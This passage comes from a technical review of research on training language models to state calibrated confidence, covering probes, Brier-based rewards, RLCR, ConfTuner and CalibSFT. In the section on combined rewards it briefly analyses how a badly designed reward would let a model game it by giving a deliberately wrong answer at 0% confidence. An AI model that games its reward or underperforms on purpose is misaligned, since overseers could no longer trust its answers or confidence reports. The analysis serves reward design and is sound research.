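The studies also support different kinds of conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues detected confidence information with probes even at positions where steering had no effect, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. Because Miao and Ungar steered the direction for stated confidence but not the one for accuracy, their results don't show whether the base model uses the accuracy information at all when it rates itself. Model size could also matter, but its effect can't be separated from that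 of the tests, which differed between the small and large models.

### What imitation can't explain

For Gemma, the swap experiment rules out the simplest form of imitation, in which a model writes a number by default, whatever its answer. Changing one stored activation changed the rating, even though the question, the answer and the request stayed the same. A method such as TracVC, which looks for influential training documents, could not have revealed this.

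A more sophisticated form of imitation fits much of the evidence. While processing the line break, the network could be predicting how sure the answer's writer is. Log loss would reward this before anyone asks for a rating, because a confident writer is likely to move on and an unsure one may add a caveat. Such a prediction would form automatically, depend on the particular answer and differ from the token probabilities. It could also indicate whether the same simulated writer would later withdraw the answer. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues therefore show that an internal evaluation affects the verbalized confidence, but they don't show whether that evaluation is the model's own or one it attributes to a writer.

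We can distinguish these possibilities where a model's knowledge differs from people's. Suppose one model answers a factual question correctly and another gets it wrong. A typical person's confidence about that question is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which model is right. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations have an advantage on such questions, which is hard to explain if the activations only predict typical human confidence. This suggests that they contain some information about what that particular model can recall.

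A similar test could be run on written confidence, which theirs did not involve. Two models would answer the same factual questions and state their confidence after answering. On the questions that only one model gets right, researchers would check whether each model's stated confidence predicts its own success better than the other model's stated confidence does. If it did, stated confidence would have to depend on something specific to the model.

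Current evidence suggests that, in some tuned models, stated confidence draws partly on an evaluation of the answer that the network makes before it is asked for a rating. This evaluation is somewhat related to correctness and more strongly related to whether the model will stand by its answer. It is not yet clear how much of the evaluation reflects the model's own knowledge and how much reflects what a person giving that answer would believe.

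### A real signal on the wrong scale

Even if an evaluation comes entirely from the model, the model has to convert it into a number or phrase. Suppose a stored signal sorts answers into three equal groups that are right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the model writes "85%", "90%" and "95%" for them. The ECE is 0.30, but the AUROC is 0.69, the same as if the model had written the correct percentages.

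Training with log loss or human ratings does not necessarily teach a model to convert its internal confidence into the correct stated number. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% to 52% on four question sets, compared with 88% for the tuned version. The same direction in the model's activations changed the stated confidence in both versions, so tuning may have raised the starting level without replacing the mechanism.

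If the scale is the main problem, we can correct the numbers without changing the network. Zhao and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right. They fitted the curve on half of Llama's graded PopQA answers and tested it on the other half, where it reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, slightly better than any of their interventions inside the model. But the curve still ranks the answers in the same order, so it can't recover information that was lost before the model wrote the number, such as the part of Gemma's stored signal that predicted which of its corrections would succeed.

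## Training confidence statements against correct answers

A developer who knows which of a model's answers are right can score its stated confidence against those outcomes instead of against what people wrote. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, so the score is lowest when c = p, the probability that the answer is correct. If p is 0.63, writing "90%" gives an average score of 0.63 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.81 = 0.306, while writing "63%" gives 0.233.

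Log loss on human text can instead train a model to overstate its confidence. In the example with 100 authors, answers marked "90%" were right 63% of the time, but log loss would still reward a model for copying the "90%".

Developers can train a model's stated confidence against correctness while keeping log loss. They can edit the training text so that the confidence stated after each answer matches the model's own record of correct answers, then train the model to predict the edited text. Alternatively, they can leave the text as it is and change the training objective so that it depends on whether the model's answers are correct.

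### GPT-3 rates its own arithmetic

Lin and colleagues wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task and divided them into subtasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each subtask that involved addition or subtraction, about 10,000 in all. If it got 19% of a subtask right, for example, the researchers put "Confidence: 19%" after every answer in that subtask, right or wrong. They then trained GPT-3 to predict these numbers, and stopped after about 2,700 examples because the Brier score on individual training answers was no longer improving.

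GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only its stated confidence could change. One test used multiplication, division and related tasks, and another used questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the second test and 21% on the training tasks, so good calibration on that test required much higher confidence than in most of the training examples.

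The table gives the results in percentage points. The calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of answers. The constant guess is the single number that scored best on the training set.

| Source of confidence | Many right answers: calibration error | Brier score | Multiply and divide: calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written numbers, trained | 16.4 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
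| P(True), trained | 38.4 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 33.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Constant guess | 31.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 15.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the written numbers generalize reasonably well to both tests. That is fair for the questions with many right answers, where the calibration error was about half that of the constant guess. On multiplication and division, it was more than twice that of the constant guess, which was well calibrated there because GPT-3's accuracy was close to what it had been in training. Despite their worse calibration, the written numbers had almost the same Brier score as the constant guess, which suggests that they separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

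In a harder case, reported in an appendix, the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead. Its calibration error on the questions with many right answers was 40.7 points, slightly worse than the constant's 39.5. Confidence above 50% was rare in that training set but appropriate for most of the test questions. GPT-3 also seemed to write a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in training.

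When GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt instead of being trained, it was visibly uncalibrated at first, began to improve at 25 examples and came close to the trained model at 50. But for this comparison the researchers averaged GPT-3's five most likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so the result reflects its token probabilities more than the number a user would have read.

### Did GPT-3 already have the information?

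Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the test suite. Lin and colleagues argue that so few examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-3 new features that worked on unfamiliar tasks, so it probably already represented something related to its chance of being right.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also tested a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 had learned rules such as "long numbers are hard". A regression that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 17.7, compared with 12.7 for a version of the trained model that expressed confidence in words. On the questions with many right answers, the scores were nearly equal, at 29.7 for the regression and 29.0 for the model. The regression was at a disadvantage because it couldn't learn how hard an operation was if the operation never appeared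 in its training set.

A linear probe on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text, was more informative, scoring 14.0 on multiplication and division. The embeddings therefore contained some information about correctness, but they came from a version of GPT-3 tuned to compare meanings, not from the model that stated its confidence. Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative, which seems right.

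Kapoor and colleagues trained models on graded answers from many question sets and read the confidence from token probabilities. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat methods that used no training. But training only a small network on the model's existing features usually generalized less well than training that could also change those features.

For the version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in words, the researchers first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then found that "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. People don't use these names to say how sure they are, so GPT-3 must have learned this use from the graded examples, not by imitating people. It could still have drawn on what it had learned from text about which sums are difficult.

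### A Brier score for tokens

*ConfTuner* changes the score instead. After the model has answered and begun to state its confidence, the method takes the probability qᵢ of each number i from 0 to 100 and computes

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This "tokenized Brier score" is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number from these probabilities. Suppose it gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3. A wrong answer then costs 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675, and a right one costs 0.055. Unlike log loss, this score depends on what the numbers mean.

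The paper proves that the expected score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its chance of being right. If that chance is 63%, the ideal model writes "63" every time.

The researchers trained three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 graded answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. Qwen's error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, so training doesn't always produce calibrated confidence, even with a loss that calibrated confidence would minimize.

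Training Llama only on percentages also improved the confidence it expressed in words. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, the trained model separated right from wrong answers better than before, with average AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.65. It also became better calibrated when it expressed uncertainty in its own phrases, such as "I'm fairly certain", which GPT-4o converted to percentages for scoring. The model had apparently learned more than which digits to output.

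### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Models that reason at length before answering usually learn by reinforcement, from a reward for each correct answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from that reward:

reward = y − (c − y)².

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and c is the model's stated confidence. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when c equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

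The reward needs both its correctness term and its Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, whereas giving its best answer with an honest 60% confidence would incur an average penalty of 0.24. With the combined reward, the wrong answer scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.36.

Log loss would not work as the confidence term here. A model that honestly stated 60% confidence would receive an expected 0.6 for correctness and an expected penalty of 0.673, for a total of −0.073. It would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scores whose penalties have a suitable bound, which excludes log loss because it has no upper limit.

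"Beyond Binary Rewards" tests its method, RLCR, on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from HotpotQA, with some of the paragraphs needed to answer them removed so that the model would sometimes lack the facts. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy from 40% to 63% but left an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR reached 62% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

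RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this explains only part of the gain in calibration. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, by a different group (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results with an algebraically equivalent reward. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned more than its average success rate.

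### When a model almost never writes a low number

Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence numbers that a model writes during training. Wang and colleagues sampled replies to mathematics problems from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and that high numbers were common even on wrong answers. They call this starting distribution the "confidence prior".

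Their explanation comes from the slope of the expected reward. For the raw score behind each possible number i, the slope is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number, uᵢ is the expected reward for writing it, and J is the model's average reward. A number can be far better than the alternatives and still gain almost nothing, because πᵢ multiplies the whole difference.

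Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "20%" with probability 0.01. The expected Brier score is 0.7225 for "95%" and 0.16 for "20%", so raising the logit for "20%" lowers the model's expected score at a rate of about 0.006 per unit. If the model wrote each number half the time, the rate would be 0.14, about 25 times as large. Sampling makes this worse, because 92% of the time a batch of eight replies would not include "20%".

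The same formula applies to the tokenized Brier score, which is this expected reward with the sign reversed. Computing the score exactly removes the noise from sampling, but not the factor πᵢ. With log loss, the gradient for the number in the training text isn't multiplied by πᵢ. If the text contains "20%" where the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that number's raw score has size 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Log loss on edited text is therefore good at teaching a model to write numbers it hardly ever uses.

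Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy, CalibSFT, takes advantage of this, although they present it as a way to widen what the model explores. Before reinforcement learning, they sample 50 replies to each question and replace the confidence stated in each reply with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right replies receive 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average confidence across replies is still 60%. They balance the examples so that every confidence target is equally common, and train the model to predict the confidence in all replies but the reasoning only in correct ones.

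Across five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination. With RLCR on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86.

In their final tests on mathematics, RLCR without this preparation reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Their claim that it only moved the model among a few high numbers, which they based on AUROC not rising during training, is therefore too strong. The narrow starting range seems to slow learning without preventing it. Because of it, the model also lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

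Supervised training can fail for a related reason. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on how often its own answers were correct. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the confidence target ranged from 5% if no answer was correct to 95% if all ten were. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan kept only questions where its most common answer was correct.

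This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the 1,107 that remained had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always writing "95%". On new questions its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this counted as a negative result and meant that the project should stop.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a step that was not in the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the same targets among the questions, it was only 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its own question. But the model now stated almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time and answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below its starting level.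 The experiment used one small model and one training run, so it is better evidence about the filter than about how well the method works without it.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models still wrote only a handful of different confidence numbers after calibration training. On mathematics, RLCR left only 15 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept. A probability-weighted average over the digits generally ranked answers better than the number the model wrote, so writing a single number discards some information. They instead reserve two tokens, train their relative probability directly with squared error, and use it as the confidence. This trained variant of P(True) gave 372 cut-offs, but someone who sees only the reply can't see the confidence.

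### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Most of these studies also tested their models on question sets not used in training. The last column gives the error on those sets before this training. The papers measure ECE differently, so comparisons are safest within a row.

| Training method | Trained on | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other sets | ECE, other sets, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConfTuner*, Llama | Multi-step facts | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
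| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Multi-step facts | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| RLCR, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Mathematics | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| RLCR, Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.23 (code) | 0.42 |

In every row, training helped on the other sets but left errors well above those on familiar questions. An error of 0.2 is large for anyone who wants to take "80%" literally. Damani and colleagues also found that on other sets, models gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so their confidence in the different answers to one question added up to more than 100%.

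Some methods hardly transferred. Fan and colleagues tested DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. A model trained with DCPO on mathematics had an ECE of 0.33 on programming problems, no better than the 0.32 of a model trained only for correct answers. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall, and its stated confidence became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

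Keeping confidence separate from the model that answers may help. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion that learns confidence from the model's attempts at mathematics. The companion's advantage over reinforcement learning methods grew when the questions changed to factual ones. But internal signals can fail to transfer between domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found no stable benefit when probes trained on one of three domains (factual recall, logic or mathematics) were applied to another.

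### An honest report or a learned mapping

Lin and colleagues define a model as honest if it can put everything it represents internally into words and does not misrepresent it. A model that only imitated a calibrated person would not be honest in this sense, but they think a model that is well calibrated on varied questions is unlikely to be only imitating.

GPT-3 could also do well without honestly reporting its internal state or imitating anyone. Every answer in a subtask had the same target confidence, so GPT-3 could learn which kinds of sum it usually got wrong. A person who had seen its past answers marked right or wrong could do the same without knowing anything about its internal state.

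A model can also learn to rate another model's answers without access to its internals. *ConfTuner* trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own. This shows that good ratings don't require inside information. It doesn't show that GPT-4o lacked such information, because GPT-4o had not had the same training.

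*Generalized Correctness Models* makes a fairer comparison, using token probabilities instead of written numbers. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on graded answers from eight models, and another on graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B alone. The first predicted Llama's successes on MMLU better, with an AUROC of 0.89 versus 0.86. It transferred well to new models but less well to new question sets, where it needed a small sample of graded answers to recalibrate its probabilities.

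This works because models find many of the same questions hard. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A general sense of difficulty is therefore enough to predict fairly well whether a model will be right. An honest report could add the small advantage that a model's own activations had on the remaining factual questions.

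Guo, Gu and colleagues examined a model's internals before and after calibration training. Before training, the model put most of its probability on high confidence digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability toward low digits for many wrong answers, while the model's internal representations stayed much the same overall. They conclude that training sharpens a confidence-related structure that was already there. This is consistent with the trained model faithfully reporting an existing signal, but that signal could be a general estimate of difficulty.

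The two explanations can both be true, because any trained confidence statement needs a mapping from something inside the model to a number. The important question is whether that mapping uses information that only this model has. None of the studies that trained written confidence tested this on questions where models disagree. A fair comparison would first require training both models on the same model's graded answers.
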